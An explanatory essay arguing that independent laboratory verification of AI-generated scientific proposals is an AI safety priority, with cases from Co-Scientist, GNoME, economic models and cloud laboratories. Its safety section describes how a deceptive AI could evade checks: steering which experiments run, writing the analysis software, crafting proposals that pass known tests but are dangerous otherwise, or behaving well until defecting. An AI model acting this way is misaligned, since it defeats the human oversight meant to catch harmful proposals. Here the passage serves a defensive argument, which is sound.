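# Funding independent verification of AI-generated scientific proposals as an AI safety priority

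## What independent verification capacity is and why AI safety wants more of it

Independent verification means that people outside an AI developer's control test the scientific proposals its AI systems produce, such as drugs, materials, biological mechanisms or engineering designs. AI systems now generate these proposals in hours or days, while cell cultures still need time to grow and clinical trials still take years. That mismatch has led AI companies and academics to call for more laboratory capacity. The narrower AI safety concern is that people will act on proposals nobody has checked, some of which will be wrong and a few of which could be dangerous.

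In *generation*, an AI system produces hypotheses, designs or other proposals that may be true or false. *Verification* means testing a proposal against something other than its author's word, such as an experiment, a build or a formal proof check. Cory-Wright gives much the same account in *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery*, an Imperial College London article, and adds that the method depends on the field: physicists rely on mathematical consistency and reproducible experiments, while medicine may need clinical trials.

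Verification is *independent* when neither the AI system nor its developer controls the people and equipment involved, and when those people do not gain from a particular result. A university laboratory with its own instruments would not be independent if the developer paid it a bonus for every success. *Verification capacity* is the number of proposals of a given kind that laboratories can test to a stated standard in a given time. A robot that measures the solubility of a thousand powders a day does not increase capacity for clinical trials. The *backlog* consists of proposals that someone wants tested and that are still waiting. If researchers submit 100 proposals a month and laboratories can test 20, the backlog grows by 80 a month. Doubling capacity would slow that growth to 60 a month.

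### From a proposal to a replicated result

Suppose an AI system proposes a new compound as a catalyst for turning carbon dioxide into methanol. Researchers would normally start with computational screening. They would simulate whether the compound is stable, search the literature for earlier attempts and compare the prediction with existing data. Screening costs little and removes proposals that contradict known physics or repeat old work. But it cannot show that anyone can make the compound, and it will miss any mistake that the simulation shares with the AI system.

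Good screening can still be demanding. In *When AI Does Science* (2025), outside researchers checked claims by KOSMOS, an AI system that analyses scientific data autonomously. KOSMOS had proposed that the activity of 12 genes predicts how long prostate cancer patients stay free of recurrence. The researchers compared these genes with thousands of random 12-gene sets, because a set that predicts no better than a random one gives doctors no information. They described both promise and pitfalls.

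An AI system's opinion of its own work is a much weaker filter. Co-Scientist, a hypothesis generator that Google built on its Gemini language model, runs tournaments in which software agents debate pairs of hypotheses and the winning hypotheses gain points under the Elo system used in chess. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scores rose with computing time across 203 research goals. Human experts also ranked Co-Scientist's answers against those of three other models on 11 goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is best and a random ordering would average 2.5, but the paper cautions that the exercise was too small for reliable conclusions.

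*The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect such gaps. Developers train language models partly on human approval, which rewards answers that look correct even when they are wrong. In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can check a fully formal proof line by line, whoever wrote it. Cornelio and colleagues doubt that this will work across the natural sciences, because scientists have no agreed set of axioms to check against (physicists have not reconciled quantum mechanics with gravity, for example) and because translating an informal claim into a formal one can introduce errors.

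So chemists have to make the catalyst. If they succeed, they know that at least one route to it works in their laboratory. Failure is harder to interpret, because the compound may be impossible to make or the recipe may be poor. Even if the procedure produces a powder, chemists still have to confirm that it is the compound the AI system described. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of AI systems that run physical experiments, makes this point about ChemAgents, which carried out six multistep chemistry tasks and then a seventh in a new laboratory. The review counts this as evidence that the system can execute prescribed tasks, but not as independent confirmation of the products.

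Characterization supplies that confirmation. Chemists measure the sample's structure, composition and purity, then run the reaction and measure how much methanol it produces. They learn whether the sample is the right substance and whether it performs under the conditions they chose. Finding out whether it poisons fish or falls apart after a year in a reactor requires separate measurements. Chemists can also credit the wrong substance if a trace of some other metal is catalyzing the reaction.

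In replication, researchers repeat a study with new data, preferably in another laboratory and with a sample they made themselves. This catches flukes, contaminated batches and results that depend on one chemist's technique. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 hypothetical proposals are true, and that a test passes 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. Eighty true proposals and 45 false ones pass, so a proposal that passes has a 64% chance of being true. If a second laboratory with the same error rates tests those 125, about 64 true and 2 false ones pass, which raises the chance to about 97%.

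The improvement depends on the two laboratories making unrelated mistakes, which is a large part of why independence is worth funding. If both use the same contaminated reagent, or the same faulty analysis software from the AI developer, all 45 false proposals may pass again, and the second test would add nothing.

### The safety argument

The argument goes back to an old idea for making a very capable AI system safe, which was to restrict it to answering questions. *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examined this kind of system, called an "Oracle AI", and found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. An oracle's answers still affect the world when people act on them. An oracle with aims of its own could give advice that gradually wins it more control, or supply a design with effects its users did not ask for.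 Even without such aims, it could give wrong answers.

People can use an answer from a source they do not trust if they can test it themselves. If an AI system proposes a catalyst for making methanol, for example, they can measure whether it works without first settling whether the system is honest or competent. How persuasively the system argued for the catalyst does not affect the result. King (2026) observes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that nature may be noisy and hard to understand, but it is not trying to deceive the experimenter. A deceptive AI system could still interfere by choosing which experiments people run or by writing the software that interprets the data, so testers need their own methods as well as their own equipment.

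All of this protects people only if they run the test before they act. When a proposal takes minutes to generate and six months to test, a company with a competitor close behind has a reason to skip the test, and so does a doctor with a dying patient. The expected harm in a year is roughly the number of untested proposals that people act on, multiplied by the share that are harmful and the average damage each harmful one does. Extra verification capacity mainly reduces the number of untested proposals that people act on, because a shorter wait tempts fewer people to go ahead without a result. A release rule, which forbids use until a proposal has passed a stated check, reduces the same number by compulsion. Supporters can also describe funding this capacity as differential development, which means changing the order in which technologies arrive so that those that reduce risk come first.

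Simple mistakes can cause serious damage even when no AI system is scheming. Cornelio and colleagues cite the Mars Climate Orbiter, a $125 million spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999 because of a mismatch between metric and imperial units. King worries that AI systems able to run whole research programmes could automate error and connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. The timing of checks then matters more, because a robot that builds whatever the software suggests leaves no time for a person to question the suggestion.

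### What a passed test leaves open

Passing a test supports only the claim that was tested, which can be far from the claim people care about, as Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs show. Gottweis and colleagues restricted the system to a list of 2,300 approved drugs, gave oncologists its 30 top-ranked candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, and tested the five most promising ones on leukaemia cells in a dish. Three reduced the cells' viability, including binimetinib, which was potent at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar. Yet an earlier phase II trial had found that binimetinib alone did little for heavily pretreated patients with one genetic form of the disease. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, which is a different claim and needs its own trial.

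In another round, the system had to find drugs with no previous preclinical evidence against this leukaemia. One of the three that the researchers tested, KIRA6, had a clear effect. It halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar and that of a non-malignant control line at 180, an 18-fold gap that Gottweis and colleagues present as a promising sign. But two other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so KIRA6 inhibited the control cells at much lower doses than it did those cancer cells. The drug would have looked far better if only the first line had been tested. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit and describe the cell experiments as a viability check that cannot replace preclinical and clinical assessment.

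Deception makes the problem worse because, unlike honest mistakes, deceptive proposals can be designed to avoid detection. A system with harmful aims could use information about a laboratory's planned tests to search thousands of candidates for one that passes them all but is dangerous in some other respect. A long run of good answers would not show that the system is trustworthy, because a system with hidden aims would have reason to answer well until a bad answer served those aims better. Testing an AI system's answers shows whether particular proposals are sound, whereas auditing the system means examining the model, its training and its behaviour to judge whether anyone should rely on it.

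### Who asks for more capacity

The most prominent recent request for more verification capacity comes from Google DeepMind, which itself builds AI systems that generate scientific proposals. Its essay *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026) draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, and takes its title from Karl Popper's view that science advances through conjectures and refutations. *Conjecture Machines* argues that AI agents have made conjectures abundant and fairly cheap to produce, while refuting them is still slow because it depends on physical work and institutions. It expects this gap to widen in most disciplines. Automated laboratories are expensive, suit only some fields, and can't make cell lines grow faster.

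The essay opens with José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London whose team had spent most of a decade working out how certain genetic elements that carry antibiotic resistance move between bacterial species. In 2024 he asked Co-Scientist the same question. Two days later it returned five ranked explanations, and the top one was his team's unpublished finding that the elements acquire tails from viruses and use them to enter new hosts. Penadés explains in Imperial's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that his team deliberately tested the system on a question they had already explored by experiment.

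The case is impressive, but the system had a shorter step to make than it might seem, because it could work from the team's 2023 paper on how these elements take viral tails. More importantly for verification, Penadés could recognise the right answer only because his laboratory had already done the work. A team without those years of experiments would have had five plausible explanations and no way to tell which to believe. DeepMind suggests that the insight would have saved his team years, and perhaps it would have, but they would still have had to test it.

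DeepMind's other main example is a search for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, or scarring. According to the essay, Gary Peltz of Stanford picked two drugs, neither of which worked, and Co-Scientist picked three, two of which did. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) report in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* that the picks were biological targets rather than drugs. The researchers tested these targets with drugs on organoids, small clusters of human cells that mimic liver tissue. Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets blocked scarring without poisoning the cells. The drug against the third did not reduce scarring and was toxic enough to rule out further development.

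Five targets are too few to show whether the scientist or the AI system chooses better. If the two successes had been randomly distributed among the five, there would have been a 30% chance that both were the AI system's picks. The case is stronger evidence for the value of testing than for the quality of Co-Scientist's proposals, since nothing in its list showed in advance which choice was toxic. Guan and colleagues also note that many drugs for this disease did well in preclinical studies and then failed in clinical trials.

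These experiments were real tests, but they were not independent as defined above. Gottweis and colleagues call them independent, but Penadés and Peltz both co-authored the Co-Scientist paper, and Google employees co-authored the liver study. The results may still be correct, but a funder should treat them as a developer's evidence about its own product until laboratories with no connection to Google repeat the experiments.

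DeepMind asks governments and funders to address the shortage in two main ways. The first is to invest in the experimental facilities that public research bodies already run and open them up, for instance by renting bench space or instrument time to researchers who want to test computational predictions. The second is to speed up automated laboratories. Because these will cost more than any single institution can afford, DeepMind suggests central capacity modeled on a user facility, a large publicly funded laboratory that awards its time to outside researchers. The company is also paying independent scientists to test hypotheses they develop with Co-Scientist, and has its own laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London.

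Google DeepMind has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. It announced in May that it would begin offering Co-Scientist to researchers (Google DeepMind, 2026), and a system that generates hypotheses is worth more to its customers when someone else pays to test them. The diagnosis may still be right, and Cory-Wright, who does not work for DeepMind, reaches a similar one. Researchers would need to measure the shortage to find out whether it is as large as they suggest.

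These calls for verification capacity are mostly about making science faster and more trustworthy. Cory-Wright writes about trust as a competitive advantage for businesses and universities. The DeepMind essay argues for laboratories on the ground that they will speed up discovery, and it mentions misuse briefly, among questions that policymakers are already addressing. This productivity case is a respectable reason to spend public money. Most published calls for capacity do not make the safety case, which is that fewer people will act on untested proposals.

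The two cases can lead funders to spend differently. A funder who wants discoveries will give laboratory time to the most promising proposals and count how many succeed. A funder who wants safety will look for proposals that somebody is about to use anyway, especially where a mistake would do serious harm, and will value a test just as much when it stops one. A new molecule cannot lawfully be sold as a medicine without clinical trials, so faster cell tests for new molecules mostly save time. But doctors in many countries may prescribe approved drugs for uses that no regulator has reviewed. Vorinostat, one of the drugs that worked in the liver organoids, is already sold as a cancer treatment, so a doctor who read about the result could prescribe it for fibrosis now. A quick, independent trial would protect patients in a way that finding more promising molecules would not.

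## How far checking lags behind AI proposals, and whether markets will close the gap

A funder worried about people acting on untested AI proposals needs to know how many proposals carry that risk, and how many of those existing laboratories could test before anyone acts on them. Comparing all AI proposals with all laboratory tests does not answer this, because most proposals are never acted on.

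### Measuring the shortage

Five numbers measure the shortage for a given kind of proposal and a given test: how many proposals arrive each month, how many tests laboratories complete each month, the backlog, the waiting time, and the share of consequential proposals tested before use. A proposal is consequential if someone intends to act on it, for example by prescribing a drug or ordering a tonne of a new material.

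Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 materials a month, laboratories can complete 50 tests, and people intend to act on only 80 of the proposals. The shortage that matters for safety is then 30 tests a month (80 minus 50), rather than 950. The other 920 proposals can go untested without hurting anyone, although some good discoveries may be missed.

Even that figure holds only if laboratories spend all 50 tests on the 80 consequential proposals. If they chose at random from the full 1,000, they would test about four of the consequential ones.

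| Situation | Consequential proposals a month | Tested | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tests, chosen at random | 80 | 4 | 76 |
| 100 tests, chosen at random | 80 | 8 | 72 |
| 50 tests, all on consequential proposals | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| The same, but two laboratories test each proposal | 80 | 25 | 55 |
| 50 tests, all on consequential proposals, after AI output doubles | 160 | 50 | 110 |

Choosing tests better helps far more here than doubling capacity, so a funder should find out how laboratories choose their tests before paying for more tests. The shortage could still grow quickly. In the last row, AI output doubles, people still want to act on 8% of it, and the shortage almost quadruples, from 30 to 110.

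If 30 more proposals arrive each month than can be tested, the backlog reaches 360 after a year. If proposals are tested in order of arrival, one that joins the queue then will wait about seven months, plus the time the test itself takes. Extra capacity shortens the queue but usually not the test.

The backlog can understate the shortage of testing, because people may give up waiting and go ahead without a test. If this happens with 30 proposals a month, the backlog stays at zero even though 37.5% of consequential proposals go into use untested. The share tested before use is therefore the most important of the five numbers, but it is also the hardest to collect, since laboratories don't know about proposals that never reached them. A funder could start by finding 100 proposals that people acted on last year and asking what test each had passed and who ran it.

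Hardly anyone seems to publish these numbers, so the evidence from particular fields is less direct.

### Materials

The best-known example of the gap is GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicts which crystals are stable. Researchers judge stability with the *convex hull*, which marks the lowest energy that a given mix of elements can reach by forming any combination of known compounds. A crystal on the hull has no lower-energy combination to break down into, so chemists have some reason to expect that it can exist. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reports that GNoME found 2.2 million structures that looked stable when compared with earlier databases. Some of these could break down into other newly found crystals, so 381,000 new crystals were on the hull once the team had added its own discoveries.

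Other scientists had independently made 736 crystals that matched GNoME's predictions, or about one for every 500 of those 381,000. The matches show that some of the predictions are right, but nobody had set out to test the list. Merchant and colleagues looked for matches in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, which records crystals that people have made and leaves out failed attempts. Chemists may therefore have tried and failed to make some of the other 380,000 or so, and we can't tell from the matches how many attempts there were or what share succeeded.

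Later comparisons have the same limitation. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) identified 17 GNoME structures that experimenters had recently made. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) may help explain why matches are rare. Among 5,000 crystals from GNoME's public release, only 3.6% used a combination of elements found in any formula in the experimental database since 1980. Google curated that release, so the whole collection may be less unusual. Still, chemists do not seem to be working on most of these combinations, which means few people are waiting for the results. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found scant evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

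A funder can estimate the real backlog more accurately by starting with a particular use. Merchant and colleagues identified 528 crystals that might conduct lithium ions well enough for solid-state batteries. Battery makers want such materials, and *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that computed candidates in this area are rarely tested experimentally on any scale. A list of 528 is also short enough for laboratories to work through.

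Better calculations can shorten a list further before laboratory work begins. *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis* (2026) re-examined 894 materials that an earlier project had reported as stable. The researchers compared each material with more competing compounds, checked that the crystal's own vibrations would not pull it apart, and recalculated its energy with a more accurate method. Only 109 passed all three checks, and the researchers prioritized 25 of those. A laboratory that can attempt five materials a month would need about 15 years for the original list and five months for the final one. The calculations may have discarded some good materials, and the laboratory could find out only by testing a sample of the rejects.

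Physicists at the University of Florida tested the reliability of such predictions by trying to make 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*). They melted the elements together with an electric arc and used X-ray diffraction to see what had formed. Six compounds took a structure that at least one database had predicted to be the most stable, but only three of these were clearly new. Two others had been discovered earlier, which the team's first search had missed, and one had a structure already known from a different mix of the same elements. Of the other 28 compounds, ten formed disordered versions, in which different elements shared positions that the prediction had kept separate, and 11 separated into other substances. The remaining seven formed a different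 structure or gave results that the team could not interpret.

At that rate, a laboratory needs about 11 attempts for each new compound. Success rates elsewhere vary widely. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that restricted its search to a well-understood family of compounds and made 15 of the 16 it predicted, and another that made none of its 15. The number of laboratories a funder needs therefore depends heavily on the quality of the proposals.

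Simple filters can improve that quality. One model estimates the risk of disorder from a compound's formula alone, and it gave all six successful predictions a risk of 20% or less. If the Florida team had dropped every target with a risk above 50%, it would have avoided at least 14 of the 34 attempts and kept all six successes. A rule chosen after seeing the results usually does worse on the next batch, but this one would be easy to try. The team also used only one method, and some of the compounds it failed to make might form under slower, gentler conditions.

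Most of the crystals on GNoME's list are hard to make, and a material that nobody has made can't hurt anyone. The riskier materials are those a company can make and wants to sell before anyone has checked whether they catch fire or release toxic dust. A funder concerned with safety would pay to study those first.

### Biology and medicine

Money can shorten delays in biology that come from queues. A funder can buy another microscope, hire technicians or pay more hospitals to join a trial. Other delays depend on what is being tested. A trial that measures five-year survival takes five years after the last patient joins, however many researchers work on it. Doctors also have to run trials in stages, because they should not give a drug to thousands of people before a small group has taken it safely.

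*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, identifies the supply of trial volunteers as a further limit. Trials often run late or stop early because too few patients join, and AI could make this worse by proposing treatments for narrower groups. If a trial needs 400 patients and hospitals can recruit 50 a month, recruitment takes eight months. If a more personalized treatment suits only one in ten of those patients, hospitals can recruit only five a month, and recruitment takes almost seven years.

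That example assumes the personalized trial needs as many patients as the general one. A treatment aimed at the right people may work much better, and researchers need fewer patients to detect a larger effect. As a rule of thumb, doubling the effect cuts the required number to a quarter, so 100 patients might be enough. Recruiting them at five a month would still take 20 months.

Faster computers have not made this kind of testing cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues cite the finding that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, despite advances in computational drug design. This pattern is called Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). But costs can fall. Genome sequencing became several orders of magnitude cheaper, largely because engineers developed new measurement methods.

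Researchers can avoid some of the wait by using a quicker test, such as measuring whether a tumour shrinks instead of whether patients live longer, or searching old medical records instead of running a trial. Such evidence can rule out weak proposals, but it does not settle the original claim. Patients in the records who took a drug may have differed from those who didn't, for instance because doctors gave it only to people strong enough to tolerate it.

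So a funder in medicine should ask for separate figures on how long proposals wait for testing and how long the tests take. If a proposal waits seven months for a laboratory and the experiment takes another six, new laboratory capacity can save at most seven of those 13 months. When a test takes ten years, more capacity will not stop impatient people from acting before the result is known.

### Mathematics

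In mathematics, checking comes closest to keeping up with AI proposals. With a proof assistant such as Lean, checking a thousand formal proofs takes more computing time than checking one, but hardly any more people. Independent checking is also easy, because anyone with the file can rerun the check on their own machine without trusting the company whose AI system wrote the proof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). To check those results, mathematicians have to either translate the arguments into Lean or read them themselves. If 200 manuscripts needed a human referee and each took a specialist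 two weeks, the job would take 400 working weeks, or about eight years for one person. Few specialists can judge any given paper, so hiring more mathematicians in general would not help much.

Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. For example, Lean can verify any claim about every even prime number greater than 2, because no such number exists. Reading the statement and its definitions usually takes far less time than reading the whole proof, but it requires someone who understands the subject, as does deciding whether the result is new or worth having.

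An error in one of these manuscripts would endanger few people, since most pure mathematics has no immediate use. Machine checking improves safety more where people act on a proof, as when engineers rely on one to show that the software in a medical device cannot enter a dangerous state. Even then, the proof doesn't cover how the patient reacts to the device.

### The forecast of a gap up to 30,000 times wider

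In *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, a position paper for a machine learning conference, Mo (2026) forecasts that the gap between scientific output and checking could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 within five years. Mo starts with measurements by METR, a research organization that tracks the length of task an AI agent can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. That length had been doubling every seven months, and then every four months in 2024 and 2025. Five years allows eight full doublings at the slower pace, which multiply the starting figure by 256, and 15 at the faster pace, which multiply it by 32,768.

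The arithmetic is sound, but task length is a poor measure of scientific output. An agent that can work for a week instead of an hour might produce one careful proposal instead of 50 careless ones. Yglesias, in the blog post *What Happens When Science Becomes Faster Than Peer Review?*, rightly calls the exact numbers speculative, but later refers to "a 10,000-fold increase in scientific output", which Mo's calculation does not show.

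Mo also holds human checking capacity constant for all five years, which rules out new laboratories, better instruments and help from software, the things a funder is deciding whether to buy. If checking capacity doubled every year instead, it would grow 32-fold, and the gap would widen by a factor of about 12 to 1,000. The forecast is just as sensitive to its other input, the doubling time, so it can't be used to decide how many laboratories to build. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Five years at that pace, with constant checking, gives a factor of about 1.5 million.

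In a smaller and more useful example from the same paper, Mo imagines a biology laboratory whose AI system suggests 10,000 variants of a compound, of which 100 (1%) exploit a quirk in the data and have no real biological effect. If exploiting the quirk earned them high scores, those 100 could fill the top of the ranking, and a laboratory that tests the 100 highest scorers would waste every test. Adding a few randomly chosen variants to each batch would help reveal the problem.

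### An economic model of checking

Even if laboratories could test every consequential proposal, companies might not pay them to. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a model of why. They imagine the economy as a range of tasks, each with two costs. The *cost to automate* is what it takes for an AI system to do the task, and it falls as computing power grows. The *cost to verify* is what it takes for a person to check the result:

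cost to verify = wage × feedback time ÷ experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether something works, which may be milliseconds for a program that fails to run and years for a business strategy. Experience makes checking easier because an expert can often spot a bad result early.

A firm hands a task to AI when the cost to automate is below *w*, the wage of a person who could do it instead. It checks the result when the cost to verify is below *B*, the most it will spend on checking. Catalini and colleagues define the *measurability gap* as the share of tasks that cost less than *w* to automate minus the share that cost less than *B* to verify.

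The dangerous tasks are those that cost less than *w* to automate but not less than *B* to check, since firms will automate them and leave them unchecked. The measurability gap does not count these tasks directly. Suppose that out of ten tasks, six are cheap enough to automate and six are cheap enough to check, but only three are both. The gap is zero, yet firms will automate three tasks without checking them. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and use the gap as a rough gauge of pressure. A funder would do better to count the unchecked tasks, which are analogous to consequential proposals that nobody tests.

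Unchecked work matters to everyone else because the firm does not bear all of the damage. Catalini and colleagues call this spillover the "Trojan Horse" externality, and they calculate it as follows:

externality = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verifiable share) × AI work deployed

Alignment measures, from 0 to 1, how closely AI systems follow what people want. The verifiable share is the part of the deployed AI work that people have the resources to check. With alignment at 0.9, a verifiable share of 60% and 1,000 units of AI work, the externality, or harm, is (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.6) × 1,000, or 40 units. Doubling the amount of AI work doubles the harm unless alignment or checking improves.

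Suppose a new coating has a 5% chance of causing $200,000 of damage, an expected loss of $10,000, and a $2,000 test would reliably reveal the problem. The test is worthwhile for society. But if the company's share of the expected loss is only $500, because most of the damage would fall on neighbours who could never trace the cause, the company saves $1,500 by skipping the test. Another laboratory nearby would change that decision only if it brought the price of the test below $500.

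Making companies pay for the harm they cause would raise *B* and give them a reason to test. Catalini and colleagues favour this, but they also want governments to pay for checking directly because they see much of it as a public good, something that many people can use at once and that is hard to charge them for. A company that discovers how a product fails gains by keeping the knowledge to itself, so other firms repeat a mistake they could have avoided. Catalini and colleagues think slowing automation is futile, and they propose public registries of outcomes, shared test standards and subsidies for independent auditors.

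The public-goods argument applies better to a laboratory's results than to its equipment. A furnace is not a public good, because only one team can use it at a time and its owner can easily charge for it. Published results are public goods, including negative ones. The Florida group reported every compound that failed to form, so any laboratory can now avoid repeating those attempts. A funder who relies on this argument should therefore insist that laboratories publish failures as well as successes.

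The model is theoretical and has not been calibrated to data. Catalini and colleagues treat *w*, *B* and the growth of computing power as given, and they do not estimate the size of the gap or when it might become dangerous. Much of the conclusion follows from the assumptions that computing power drives down the cost to automate and that human experience governs the cost to verify. Cheaper instruments can enter the model as shorter feedback times, but it does not predict how quickly they will arrive. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, enjoyed the paper's ideas but suspected that its theory sections were partly for show, as he wrote in his newsletter *Import AI 447*.

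Catalini and colleagues list protein folding alongside mathematical proof as an area where people can easily check an AI system's answer, but checking the predicted structure of a protein that nobody has measured requires an experiment. Mo cites a 2025 analysis of 74 structures of a receptor family, which found that AlphaFold 3, an AI system that predicts molecular structures, got the overall shape right but often put the attached molecule in the wrong place. Researchers found those errors because they had experimental structures to compare with.

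People gain the experience to check difficult work by doing easier work first, and firms may stop hiring beginners once AI can do that easier work. This part of the model deserves a funder's attention even without numbers. In the model's simplest version, halving practice time eventually halves experience and doubles the cost of checking. Something similar could happen in laboratories that buy robots and stop training students. The robots would produce diffraction patterns quickly, but fewer people could tell a new crystal from a disordered version of a known one.

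### Private laboratories

Companies are already building automated laboratories, which is the best reason to doubt that public money is necessary. Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs are developing laboratories in which AI systems help choose experiments and learn from the results. Lila announced $200 million of initial funding in March 2025, and Periodic announced $300 million that September. Periodic co-founder Ekin Dogus Cubuk also co-wrote the GNoME paper. Ginkgo Bioworks sells automated laboratory work to outside customers.

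These companies have good commercial reasons to test. Experimental results can train better AI models, and a firm selling a catalyst that doesn't work will soon lose customers. Private laboratories can also be fast. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, a paper from the French company Altrove and the Technical University of Munich, report making seven of 16 predicted materials in three days of experiments, and they disclose the nine failures. Di Gianluca and colleagues add that, by the Prein team's own account, chemists had already reported six of the seven materials.

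Markets should work well when buyers can measure what they care about soon after delivery. A chemical company can put a new catalyst in a reactor and see how much methanol comes out, so a seller gains little by exaggerating. Buyers are less able to detect that a product causes cancer 20 years later, and they may not check whether it poisons a river downstream. In those cases, the seller can profit from a product that does more harm than good. *Seeing real value from AI*, an MIT Sloan article by Murray, quotes Catalini comparing unchecked deployment to technical debt that builds up unseen and eventually comes due.

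It also matters who runs the tests. In the example of 80 consequential proposals and 50 tests, the AI developer could build its own laboratory and test the remaining 30. All 80 would then be tested, and the developer may well catch many of its own mistakes. But independent laboratories would still test only 50, and anyone who used the other 30 would have only the developer's word that they passed. Outside scrutiny can change a result. When other chemists re-examined the data behind 41 compounds that the automated A-Lab had reported as new, they concluded that none were new. They needed access to the data and a reason to check it, but not a new laboratory.

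Mo argues that science lacks the capacity to check AI output, whereas Catalini and colleagues put more weight on the incentive to check. The evidence suggests that the main obstacle varies by field. Di Gianluca and colleagues chose arc melting partly because it is quick and inexpensive, yet they found few earlier studies that had tested the databases' predictions across many chemical systems. Probably few people had a reason to spend months checking someone else's list, especially when most of the results would be failures. That explains the shortage of studies better than expensive equipment does. In medicine, the shortage of trial volunteers would limit a neutral laboratory as much as a company. Checking unformalized mathematics takes the time of particular experts, who may already be independent but have other work to do.

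Before building new testing capacity, a funder can find out whether it is needed. It could choose 20 proposals that people are about to use and ask several commercial and university laboratories to quote a price and start date for testing them. The contract would bar any payment from the developers and require publication whatever the result. If the laboratories could start within a few weeks, the capacity already exists and the funder only needs to pay for tests. If they quoted a year's wait, that would support building more. If they had room but refused the terms, perhaps because they hoped to win work from the same developers, independence would be scarcer than capacity.

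## Funding shared cloud laboratories

If laboratories quote a wait of a year, a funder could pay for a *cloud laboratory*, an automated laboratory where outside users run experiments remotely by submitting instructions or code. One set of machines can serve hundreds of teams that could not afford their own. The US government committed $380 million to 20 of these laboratories in July 2026, so a funder now has to work out what that network will not cover.

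### How a cloud laboratory runs an experiment

Suppose an AI system has designed an enzyme that is predicted to still work after ten minutes at 70°C, and an outside team wants to check. The team starts by writing the protocol as code. A technician can follow an instruction like "warm it and add a little buffer", but a robot needs the exact temperature, volume, timing and position of every sample. The team should also include two controls: an ordinary enzyme that this much heat destroys, and a heat-resistant one that keeps working. If the ordinary enzyme still works after heating, the heater probably failed.

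Boston University (2026) wants to spare its users most of this programming. A researcher would ask what happens if a particular gene is added to a bacterium, software would design a test that meets safety guidelines, and the researcher would click a button to run it. An independent tester should still read the plan and be able to change it. If the enzyme's developer also supplied the planning software, the software might choose conditions that make the enzyme look better than it is.

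Next, the laboratory checks whether it can run the experiment safely. Software can compare the requested volumes and temperatures with the instruments' limits, or simulate the run on a digital twin, a computer model of the laboratory. Staff look for hazards such as chemicals that react violently, and screen biological requests for misuse.

A scheduler then finds time on each instrument. Samples can spoil between steps, which complicates the scheduling. If the team has to measure the enzyme within five minutes of heating it, the measuring instrument must be free then, even if another user wants it for a six-hour run.

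Robots carry out the steps, with people on call. At A-Lab, a materials laboratory in Berkeley, robots mix powders, bake them and scan the products with X-rays overnight. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, everything stops when a rack jams or a sample spills. A graduate student gets an email and a Slack alert, and can try to fix the problem from bed using the laboratory's cameras.

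Finally, the instruments measure the samples and the laboratory returns the data. In its call for proposals, the US National Science Foundation (NSF, 2025) requires the laboratories in its network to report in detail on methods, quality control and data analysis. A tester also needs the raw readings, the calibration records and any failed runs to tell whether the enzyme actually survived or the analysis software misread the signal.

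In a *self-driving laboratory*, software also uses earlier results to choose the next experiment. This helps in the search for the best enzyme, because the software can concentrate on whatever is working. But someone checking a claim should usually fix the conditions in advance, and include some in which the enzyme may well fail. Funders of verification can therefore treat self-driving software as optional.

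### Which experiments suit automation

*Automating Scientific Discovery* (Yang, 2024) suggests that self-driving laboratories work best when there are huge numbers of possible designs, no good theory for choosing among them, and quick or cheap experiments that robots can handle. One of its examples is a robot arm at Boston University that crushed 3D-printed structures to find designs that absorb more energy. The first two conditions matter mainly for discovery, but the third matters just as much for checking proposals.

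Tests on cells and proteins are often suited to automated laboratories. Measuring how a drug such as KIRA6 affects 50 leukaemia cell lines would be tedious for a person, but robots do this kind of work well. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected an AI agent to Ginkgo's robots and ran more than 36,000 different reactions for making proteins without living cells. The team says this cut the cost of producing protein by 40% compared with a published benchmark, according to Scientific American.

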